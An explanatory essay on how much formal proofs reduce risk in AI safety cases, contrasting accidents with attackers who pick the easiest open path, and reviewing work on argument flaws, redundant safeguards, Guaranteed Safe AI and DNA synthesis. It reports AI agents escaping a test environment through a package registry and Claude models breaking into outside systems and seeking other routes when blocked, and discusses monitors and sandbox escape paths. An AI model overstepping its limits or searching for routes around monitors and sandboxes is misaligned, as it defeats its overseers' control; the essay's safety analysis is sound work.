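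A perfect proof about the isolation software would cut the expected risk by a factor of about 3.5. But the true total exceeds the limit only if the company has misjudged persuasion, which has a 1% chance with or without the proof. So proofs can remove most of the expected risk in this example without reducing the doubt about whether the agent meets the limit. The reverse can also happen, when no proof can reduce a risk but decades of records have established its size.

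Readers usually have to ask the developer where the doubt in a safety case lies. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask how confident the developer is in its top claim, or at least which parts of the case it thinks are weakest. DeepMind listed defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, and maintained that the case would hold for the near future. It did not estimate the risks from these defeaters or explain why they were acceptable. The argument may also contain a mistake that nobody has noticed, which a list of defeaters would not include.

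### Accidents add up, but attackers choose

The bound 1/(1 − f) assumes that the risks on different paths add up. This holds for the average number of accidents. If one path leads to an average of 0.40 accidents per decade and another to 0.20, the total is 0.60, and closing the first path leaves 0.20. Small probabilities add up in nearly the same way.

An attacker chooses which path to try rather than picking at random. Suppose an attacker has time for one attempt, knows the odds, and would succeed with probability 0.40 on one path and 0.20 on the other. The attacker takes the first path, so the risk is 0.40, not the sum of the two. If a proof closes that path, the attacker takes the other and the risk falls to 0.20. If both paths offer 0.40, the company reduces the risk only by closing both, because the attacker can use whichever path stays open.

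For an attacker of this type, the risk reduction factor is

(chance of success on the best path before) / (chance of success on the best path still open)

The table compares the two models for a proof that closes one path at 0.40.

| Other paths, still open | Factor if the risks are accidents | Factor if an attacker makes one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One at 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 | 0.40 / 0.20 = 2 |
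| One at 0.40 | 0.80 / 0.40 = 2 | 0.40 / 0.40 = 1 |
| Ten at 0.04 | 0.80 / 0.40 = 2 | 0.40 / 0.04 = 10 |

The last row shows that the presence of an attacker does not always make proofs less valuable. If the provable path was by far the easiest way in, closing it forces the attacker onto much harder paths, however many there are. The factor depends on the best remaining path, so proofs matter little if the attacker can do equally well by persuading a member of staff.

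The best defence also depends on the kind of risk. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) solved for the best way to divide a limited budget among sites. The defender should concentrate the money where it has the most effect if the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is a strategic opponent. Both strategies differ from the common practice of dividing the budget in proportion to risk.

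An attacker who can make many attempts is even more dangerous. In the last row of the table, an attacker who tries each of the eleven paths once, with independent chances, succeeds about 60% of the time before the proof and 34% afterwards, so the proof reduces the chance of success by a factor of only 1.8. With unlimited fresh attempts, any path that has some chance of working eventually works. Kang and Kim describe an AI attacker as a loop that proposes inputs, runs them and keeps whichever one succeeds. The attacker needs only one input that works, while the defender has to establish a claim about every possible input. According to their account, OpenAI's agents left a test environment in July 2026 through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access.

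### Closing one path can change the others

Attackers who adapt also make the original shares hard to measure. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) illustrates this with invented records of two types of attack. The defender has only the bottom row of the table, while the attackers also know the two rows above it.

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
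|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Weak | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack A looks to the defender about four times as likely to succeed as attack B, but only because nearly all the strong attackers used A. Strong and weak attackers both do better with B. If the defender blocks A because it looks more dangerous, and the attackers switch to B, each group succeeds about twice as often as before.

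The maintenance company could make the same mistake. Most serious intrusions in its logs might have come through the sandbox, and few through staff accounts. Staff accounts may be hard to exploit, or skilled attackers may not yet have had a reason to try them. In the second case, attackers will turn to staff accounts if a proof closes the sandbox route, and an estimate of f from the logs would overstate what the proof achieves.

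Brown and Cox add that attackers can do research before they choose an attack. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one type of attack to 100,000, or the deaths from both types to 200,000. If the attacker goes only by these odds, the defender should put everything into defending against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 60% chance that they use B and a 40% chance that they turn to A. Defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000). Splitting the defence saves an expected 576,000, because it also helps when the attacker turns to A (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000).

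Publishing a risk assessment can also affect the risk. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, the attacker reads the defender's ranking and attempts the attack ranked most likely to succeed. A safety case that lists its weakest claims, as reviewers reasonably want, could guide an attacker in the same way. Developers might give the full list only to reviewers, but the public would then have less to check.

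Ezell and colleagues held in 2010 that assessing the probability of an attack is not fundamentally different from assessing that of an engineering failure, because both depend on what the analyst currently knows. Brown and Cox disagreed, but they accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, for example with decision trees. For a safety case, this means making a new estimate of the total risk after the proof, based on the choices attackers would then make, instead of subtracting the risk of the path the proof closed from the old total.

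Risk can also shift when nobody is trying to get around a safeguard. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques which make an advanced AI follow instructions reliably can also make it more useful to people who give it harmful ones. It adds that less autonomous AI systems may be less likely to pursue their own goals but more likely to be misused, because they are less likely to resist. Proofs of obedience would have the same side effect. If the company proves that its agent obeys only people who hold a key, a stolen key or a corrupt employee becomes more useful to an attacker.

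### Whether a misaligned AI is more like an accident or an attacker

Whether an AI's risks add up or follow the easiest path to harm depends on how the AI goes wrong. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide the risks from AI partly by who the adversary is. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake there is no adversary, as when an AI that runs a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs repair. Shah and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think that standard safety engineering can make severe harm from mistakes very unlikely. For misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider.

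Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, expect more failures of the accidental type. They generally gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, as it would if the model consistently pursued the wrong goal, and variance is the part that differs. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, the share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On easy questions, this share was smaller for larger models. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may sometimes resemble industrial accidents, and are less likely to come from the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

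Their measure is a fraction of whatever error remains, so it has the same weakness as the residual share. An online critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of the model's error is variance, but it could still pursue a harmful goal. The critique also objects that a small model may be consistently wrong because it lacks ability, not because it has a bad goal. In reply, the researchers accepted that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment and that their use of "coherence" had caused confusion.

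Hägele and colleagues did not think their tasks involved badly specified training goals, and they worried that bias would come to dominate where the goals were wrong. They also tested models from 2025, which are much less capable than current ones. Their results give some reason to expect accidents in long tasks, but do not show that a highly capable model would fail mainly by accident.

The incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 fall between the two models. During security exercises, Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to escape oversight, so the models were not adversaries in the usual sense. But they pursued the task recklessly, and the most worrying of them looked for another route when one failed. Blocking a single route may do little to stop a system like that, even if it isn't trying to cause harm.

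How the risks combine therefore depends less on the AI's intentions than on whether it searches for ways around obstacles. An agent that occasionally sends a wrong command causes accidents, and the risks on its different paths add up. An agent that searches will tend to find the easiest open path, whether it wants to harm anyone or only to finish its task. Agents get better at searching as they become more capable, so the attacker model should fit them better.

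For the actions their proof covers, Moon and Varshney don't have to judge how well the AI can search, because they allow it to request anything. The company still has to make that judgment for every path outside the proof. Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who cannot predict an attacker choose the option with the least bad worst case. If the company has two equal paths and a proof that closes one of them, the accident model gives a risk reduction factor of 2 and the attacker model gives 1. A company that does not know which model fits its agent should count on a factor of 1 until it has closed the other path.

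## Doubt about the argument itself

The reasoning in a safety case can be wrong even if every proof and test in it is sound. Suppose the company calculates that its maintenance agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, but one in a thousand arguments of similar quality contains a serious mistake that nobody has noticed. The chance of such a mistake then matters far more than the calculated risk. Adding more proofs doesn't remove this doubt, because no proof covers the whole argument.

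### The risk that a calculation leaves out

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that combines the two. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A risk calculation supplies only P(X given A). Suppose this is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is one in a hundred. Then:

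P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

If the calculated risk of catastrophe is one in a billion, but allowing for a possible flaw in the argument raises the total to one in 100,000, the total is ten thousand times the calculated risk. The possible flaw accounts for about 99.99% of that total, so a more precise calculation of the one-in-a-billion figure would barely change it. In their example, Ord and colleagues assume a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which gives a total of about one in a million.

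The evidence offered for the one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is data on retracted papers. According to one estimate, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all examined their papers as closely as the top journals do. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true error rate is probably higher. However, biomedical papers are only a rough stand-in for safety cases.

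P(X given not A) is harder to estimate. It is roughly the risk a reader would assume without the argument, so it depends on whether the disaster has a plausible cause. Ord and colleagues use this to answer the objection that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. An agent that writes code and runs commands could plausibly cause serious harm in several ways, so the company can't dismiss the second term as easily.

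Another objection is that doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but if the calculated risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Doubt about the argument makes little difference to a calculated risk of 10%.

### Particle colliders

Their main example is the safety of particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. Physicists calculated that a collider at Brookhaven in the United States had a less than two in a billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. If each of the roughly 30 steps in that calculation had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

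The safety argument for that collider did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Tegmark, who later argued for provably safe AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. They corrected the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw does not seem to have hidden a real danger. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, which is why the formula needs P(X given not A) as well as the chance of a flaw.

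At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the main fear was that collisions would create black holes. The physicists Giddings and Mangano offered three arguments against it in 2008:

- Any such black holes would decay almost at once.
- If they did not decay, they could be dangerous only by shedding their electric charge quickly, which current physics suggests they could not do.
- If they could do that too, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe.

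Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each argument covers the possibility that the previous one is wrong, but they still thought the case incomplete. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths requires the second term of the formula to be below about 0.00000015. Even if only one in 10,000 such arguments had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had justified a figure that low. By contrast, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which can describe the risk only if the physics is right.

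Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take calculated risks at face value. A calculated risk of one in a billion would still become about one in ten million, because there is a 10% chance that they are right and the estimate should be one in a million.

### What a proof does to the doubt

A proof that a catastrophe is impossible sets P(X given A) to zero, but the second term remains. The proof can reduce this term only by making a flaw less likely. Ord and colleagues split an argument into a theory, a model and calculations:

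P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations are correct)

An argument's theory, model and calculations have each failed in practice. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody then knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so they expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

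A machine-checked proof mostly removes errors of calculation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the theory is adequate with probability 99.9%, the model is adequate with probability 99%, and the calculations are correct with probability 90%. The chance of a flaw is then about 11%, and a proof that makes the calculations certain cuts it to about 1.1%. If careful testing had already raised the probability that the calculations are correct to 99.9%, the proof would only cut the chance of a flaw from 1.2% to 1.1%. Proofs therefore help most when the weakest part of an argument is a long chain of detailed reasoning, as in a large program, and help little when the main worry is whether the model fits the world.

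### When a proof multiplies the risk down

A proof is worth more when another safeguard protects against the same failure. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) studied systems with two safeguards, called channels, where either can prevent the accident alone. Their work was motivated by the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and its developers had to show that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands (occasions when it must act). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

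If both safeguards are complex programs, engineers cannot simply multiply their failure rates. Experiments show that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands will therefore probably fail together more often than once in a million.

Littlewood and Rushby found that multiplication does work if one safeguard is simple enough that it might be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters, however long people use it. Let pA be the probability that the complex safeguard, A, fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple one, B, is imperfect. Then:

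P(both fail on a random demand) ≤ pA × pB

The argument has three steps:

1. Both safeguards can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B always works.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect before the demand arrives. If pA is known, learning that B is imperfect says nothing about whether A will fail this time, so the two probabilities multiply.

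The result depends on treating the two safeguards differently, by considering A's failures but B's imperfection. A's failures vary from one demand to the next, so B's failures could cluster on the same difficult demands. B's imperfection cannot cluster this way because it is a fixed property of B.

In practice nobody knows pA or pB exactly, and evidence about one may affect beliefs about the other. If A fails a test, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood what both safeguards were meant to do. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for the probability of a fault common to both:

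P(failure) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

PA and PB are the assessor's estimates assuming no common fault. With C at one in 100,000, PA at one in 1,000 and PB at one in 100, the limit is about two in 100,000, and half of that comes from C. If PA and PB both improve to one in 10,000, their product falls to one in 100 million, but the limit stays at about one in 100,000. Guidance for British nuclear plants recommends against claiming a figure below one in 100,000 for common faults, however good the evidence.

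In 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 lost power because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had a separate low-fuel warning, but suppressed it unless both main fuel computers had failed. The rule for judging whether a computer was healthy was wrong, and this single fault both left a faulty computer in charge of the fuel pumps and kept the warning from appearing.

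Littlewood and Rushby treat a valid proof as a reason to lower PB, but not as a guarantee of perfection, because the specification may be wrong. They consider values of PB between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible.

### Same path or separate branches

Suppose the company has found in tests that its monitor misses 1 in 100 escapes, and estimates a 2% chance that its verified sandbox has a flaw that matters. An escape has to get past both, so the two figures multiply to 0.02%. A shared fault, such as a flaw in the machine that runs both, might add 0.03%, for a total of 0.05%.

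Now suppose the risk of catastrophe through persuasion is 0.5%, and that every successful escape would lead to a catastrophe. If the company expects one escape attempt, its total risk is about 0.55%, because risks on separate branches add. Harmful persuasion requires no escape, so even a perfect sandbox cannot bring the total below 0.5%, and the limit of 1/(1 − f) still applies.

The formula also assumes that demands arrive at random. An attacker who searches for a weakness may eventually find a method that defeats the monitor every time, raising pA to 1. The proof alone then limits the risk to pB, or 2% in this example, before adding the common fault. Long use has a similar effect, because a safeguard that fails on one demand in 1,000 will almost certainly fail at least once in 10,000 demands, whereas a perfect one never will.

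A monitor can also cause an accident by raising a false alarm. In 1997, as the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 tried to recover from a series of stalls, the aircraft's monitoring software reset a system that fed the cockpit displays, and the instruments went blank. The software treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor met its specification, so proving that it did would not have revealed the problem.

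### Two legs and their shared assumptions

Two arguments, or "legs", may support the same claim, just as two safeguards may stop the same accident. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) combine a leg based on testing with a leg based on proof to support the claim that a protection system fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

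For the testing leg, 4,603 consecutive failure-free demands give 99% confidence, provided the tests represent real use. If the company is only 99% sure that they do, its doubt roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%, and more tests of the same type would not remove the added doubt. For the proof leg, the claim is certain if the specification captures what the engineers wanted, so the doubt is at most the chance that it does not.

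Bloomfield and Littlewood then take more pessimistic figures. They assume that the tests leave a 10% doubt even if they are representative, and that each leg's assumptions have a 10% chance of being false. The testing leg alone gives 81% confidence and the proof leg alone 90%. If the assumptions are independent, the doubt that remains with both legs is at most:

0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019

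The first product is the probability that the proof's assumptions fail and the tests are representative but misleading. The second is the probability that both sets of assumptions fail. Together, the legs give 98.1% confidence.

Bloomfield and Littlewood think independence is unlikely. If the company discovers that its tests do not represent real use, it has reason to wonder whether it also misunderstood the system when it wrote the specification. The table applies their formula to assumptions that tend to fail together.

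| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from both legs |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 98.1% |
| 5% | 94.5% |
| 10% (they always fail together) | 90% |

In the last row, the testing leg adds nothing to the proof. This could happen if the company's testers and proof writers worked from the same list of ways out of the sandbox. If the list left out the tool that downloads software packages, the testers would never try that route and the proof would not cover it.

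Developers can try to choose legs of the argument with different weaknesses, but even physicists find independent checking difficult. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study which found that physicists had been overconfident for more than a century about the accuracy of their published measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light.

Doubts about two risk estimates can also add up when an assessor multiplies the estimates. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is. Multiplying the two bounds implies that both safeguards fail together less than once in 100 million demands. The assessor can be 85% confident in that result, because the doubts of 5% and 10% add to 15%.

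### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter way to write safety cases that makes these doubts explicit. Each step should be deductive, so that the smaller claims guarantee the larger one. Writers then search for defeaters and may ask a separate team to build a "countercase" arguing that the system is unsafe.

Assurance 2.0 treats doubts differently according to what the writers find:

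| Doubt | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning contains a known type of mistake | The company argues from one safe week to a safe year | Build the case from a small set of standard argument steps that exclude the mistake |
| The evidence is too weak or does not fit the claim | The company tested an earlier version of the agent | Find better evidence or weaken the claim |
| Some evidence contradicts the claim | A tester escaped from the sandbox | Show that the evidence is mistaken, or change the system or the case |
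| A doubt remains after investigation | An automatic code checker still gives minor warnings | Accept it as a residual doubt only if its risk is negligible |

Before accepting residual doubts, a safety case's writers have to consider how many there are, how likely the associated faults are, and how severe they would be. Ten minor warnings may be acceptable when hundreds are not. The case meets the standard Bloomfield and Rushby call "indefeasibility" only if no credible new information would change its conclusion.

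AI tools may make unnoticed mistakes more common. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that AI-written documents can look coherent even when no one really understands them. They propose requiring the people who decide whether to deploy a system to show that they can explain and challenge its safety case.

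### Whether to put numbers on confidence

Researchers disagree about whether to turn the remaining doubt into a number. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. Five used Bayesian networks (diagrams of how the probabilities of claims depend on each other), five used theories for combining evidence, and two used other techniques. They made small changes to examples published by the methods' inventors and got implausible results from all 12. They also worried that numbers give a false sense of precision.

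In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby recommended calculating confidence in a claim by multiplying together the confidence in each of the claims below it. Their *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) no longer recommends this for general use, because it almost always gives very low confidence in the top claim and largely ignores how the argument works. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied the calculation to part of a case about cyberattacks and found that 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in each of seven components. Even 95% may not be enough. If the remaining 5% doubt comes with a 2% chance of catastrophe, it adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, which is the company's whole limit.

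The revised method combines confidence differently for different types of argument. For independent legs that support the same claim, it multiplies the doubts, so 95% confidence from testing and 90% from code analysis combine to 99.5%. This figure drops to about 90% if the assessor is only 90% sure that the legs are independent and sufficient. For separate hazards, the method averages the confidence in each, weighted by its share of the risk. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and confidence of 90%, 95% and 80%, the average is 90.5%.

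Bloomfield and Rushby maintain that the revised method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, partly because assessors must first check the logic without any numbers. They think leaving numbers out has its own dangers, and cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. But they also cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, before which managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, despite engineers' warnings about seals in cold weather.

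The confidence figure from the rule for separate hazards is easy to misread. The 90.5% is the probability that the system copes with whichever hazard arises. A safety case that requires every branch to hold needs the probability that all three claims are true, which would be about 68% if they were independent and could never exceed 80%, the confidence in the weakest claim.

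## Whether the specification and the world model are right

Littlewood and Rushby would not call a program perfect just because someone had proved it correct, since its specification might be wrong. Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI build their main objection on the same point:

1. A formal proof establishes that a model of a system satisfies a specification.
2. People want to know that the real system won't harm them.
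3. The proof tells them this only if the model matches the world well enough and the specification rules out the harms they care about.
4. No proof can establish either condition, because the world and people's intentions are not mathematical objects.

A world-model gap is a mismatch between the model and the world, and a specification gap is a harm that the specification does not rule out. An engineer can prove that a detailed specification satisfies a simpler one, but someone still has to judge whether the simpler one is right.

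Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI largely accept all four steps. They disagree with the critics about how large the gaps are and whether checking a specification and a world model is easier than checking the system directly.

### Whether proof only moves the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the popular software-testing tool Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that using a world model only moves the problem ("you've just moved it around a bit"), because developers then have to convince everyone else that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing possible harms and asking why each would or wouldn't happen. The talk still recommends formal verification as one of several methods.

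Replacing one question with another helps if the new question is easier. The proof about the payment guard replaced a question about every possible order with the question of whether $100 is the right limit, which a manager can answer. A formula for "harmful advice" helps much less, because deciding whether the formula is right is about as hard as judging the advice.

Another critic, Andrew Dickson, focuses on the world model. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and a prover that had such rules would still need detailed data about the starting state. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes.

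Dickson uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, as an example of what proofs do achieve. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the lander's own software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the physical landing or about a short circuit in the computer. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions. If so, f is 0.2, and even perfect software proofs would cut the total risk by a factor of only 1.25.

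Omohundro thinks this underrates ordinary engineering. Engineers have no exact model of a river or a lorry, but they follow tested design rules, and their bridges stand for decades or centuries. A proof assistant could check that an AI-designed bridge follows those rules. The counterargument is that the rules are written for designers who want the bridge to stand, and one who wanted it to fall could search for a plan that obeys every rule and still collapses. Omohundro agrees that current rules would not withstand a powerful adversary, and wants engineers to replace them with stricter ones.

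### Cautious models and forbidden states

Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a world model has to be cautious but doesn't have to be exact. Let W be everything the real system could do, M everything the model allows, and S everything the specification permits. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". Then:

(W ⊆ M) and (M ⊆ S) ⟹ W ⊆ S

The proof establishes that M ⊆ S but leaves W ⊆ M unproven. That remaining claim is weaker than the claim that the model is exactly right. For example, a model whose only constraint is that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45. Moon and Varshney's proof is an extreme case of this, because it lets the AI request anything in a fixed set of forms.

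A more cautious world model makes M larger, so M ⊆ S becomes harder to prove and may become false. A cautious model of a human reader would have to allow almost any reaction to a message, so hardly any message would be provably safe. Ammann accepts that Guaranteed Safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots and expects it to work better for electrical grids and supply chains.

The claim W ⊆ M can also be false without anyone noticing. Proofs about software usually assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring ones, and attackers have used this to extract cryptographic keys. Omohundro proposes modelling the electronics as well and proving that programs never use the dangerous access patterns. That would deal with Rowhammer, but the proof would then depend on the model of the electronics.

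Ammann would address the specification gap by forbidding particular states instead of trying to define everything people value. A specification for an AI that runs a power grid could forbid overloading any line and leave the rest to the AI. Engineers can simplify the proof further by keeping a basic, verified controller on standby. Before each action, a checker tests whether the basic controller could still bring the grid back to safety afterwards. If it couldn't, the basic controller takes over at once. The proof then has to cover only a few steps ahead.

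Someone still has to choose the forbidden states. An AI that cut off a hospital to avoid overloading a line would satisfy this specification.

Ammann also recommends runtime monitors, which compare sensor data with the model's predictions and switch the system to a cautious mode if the two don't match. Monitors can catch errors in the world model that nobody found beforehand, but only if the sensors measure the right thing, the mismatch appears before the harm, and the system has a safe mode to switch to. The monitoring software on American Airlines Flight 903 failed because its model of a plausible roll rate was wrong.

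Guaranteed Safe AI at least puts its assumptions in writing, and Ammann makes the same point about its specifications. A company that trains an AI on a list of written principles, for example, can't easily tell how the principles affect the AI's behaviour, whereas anyone can read a formal specification. That helps only if readers are good at finding what a specification leaves out.

### The dispute over DNA synthesis

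Besides requiring proofs of safety from DNA synthesis machines, Tegmark and Omohundro wanted AI systems to produce only biochemical designs that are "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds replied that this was asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

According to Dickson, a direct proof would require predicting precisely how a new virus affects people, which would mean simulating the virus and a human body together for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell of about two billion atoms, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

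Omohundro answered that the machine would not have to judge safety at all. A biosafety board would decide which sequences are acceptable and sign each one with a cryptographic key, and the machine would make only signed sequences. For every sequence s, the specification would be:

the machine makes s ⟹ the board has signed s

This claim is about software and cryptography, where proofs work well. The machine would also carry sensors that detect tampering and erase its keys.

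The reply makes the proposal feasible by changing what is proved. The original wording promised designs that were provably safe for humans. With an approved list, nothing is proved about human safety, and the claim that the listed sequences are harmless rests on the board's judgement. Dickson adds that a buyer can't confirm that the physical machine matches the one in the proof without inspecting it in detail, and a full inspection may be impractical.

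Ammann thinks a proof could cover some of the biology. A virus has to enter human cells to infect a person. A checker would pair each protein that a sequence encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. Each calculation would cover a patch of cell membrane about 200 nanometres across, rather than a whole body. If no pair could let the virus in, it couldn't infect anyone.

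This test is cautious in Ammann's sense, because it would also reject some useful sequences, such as gene therapies meant to enter cells. Ammann concedes that the full plan is too hard for current technology. Even if the test worked, it would depend on the accuracy of the protein models and on the assumption that ruling out infection rules out harm. A toxin or a crop disease could do great damage without infecting a person.

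| Rule for the machine | What a proof could establish | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Make only sequences that are safe for humans | Nothing yet, because nobody can state the rule formally | The whole claim |
| Make only sequences that a board has signed | The machine's software rejects every unsigned sequence | The board judges correctly and protects its key, and the machine matches its design |
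| Make only sequences that cannot enter human cells | No modelled pair of proteins allows entry | The protein models are right, and no serious harm comes by another route |

The signed list is the only one of the three rules that engineers could plausibly enforce soon. Despite its narrow wording, it would also stop an attacker from getting an unlisted sequence from a compliant machine, even though nobody has proved anything about biology. The benefit depends on how many machines comply and on whether an attacker could do harm with listed sequences.

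### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both accidents involved MCAS, a flight-control function that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

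On the Lion Air flight that crashed in 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor that MCAS relied on read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS kept pushing the nose down, and the crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in its final report (2019), including the reliance on one sensor, Boeing's mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react to a malfunction, and problems with maintenance and the crew's response. Ethiopian investigators concluded in their final report (2022) that the most probable cause of the 2019 Ethiopian Airlines crash was repeated MCAS commands triggered by a false sensor reading.

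The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumptions in a 2019 report. Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots would cope if MCAS activated wrongly, but it had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause this. The test pilots therefore never faced the shaking control column and the other warnings that the same failure triggers.

Engineers could probably have proved that MCAS moved the tail exactly as its requirements specified, and that claim would have held during both crashes. The errors were in the requirement to act on one sensor and in an informal world model in which pilots quickly recognised and corrected the problem.

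Boeing also made a mistake that a proof could have caught. Its requirements called for a warning on every MAX when the two sensors disagreed, but the software showed the warning only on aircraft with an optional display. Lion Air had not bought the display, and the Indonesian committee listed the missing warning as another contributing factor.

Before the MAX returned to service, the US Federal Aviation Administration required MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time the angle became too steep. These new requirements were simple enough that engineers could have proved the software met them before the first crash, if anyone had thought to require them. A single case can't show how often requirements are the main problem, but this one happened despite an experienced manufacturer, a regulator and a mature safety process.

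### How often AI-written specifications miss the point

AI now writes many specifications as well as the programs and proofs. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, or might want both 2s gone, leaving 1, 3, 4. An AI could write a precise specification for either reading and prove a program correct against it, but only the user knows which reading is right.

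Lahiri distinguishes two ways a specification can be wrong. It is unsound if it rejects correct behaviour and incomplete if it accepts incorrect behaviour. An unsound specification usually causes trouble early, because a correct program fails verification, but an incomplete one lets a wrong program through. Experts rated an AI-written specification for finding the elements that two lists share as "strong", although an empty list would have satisfied it, as in the sorting example.

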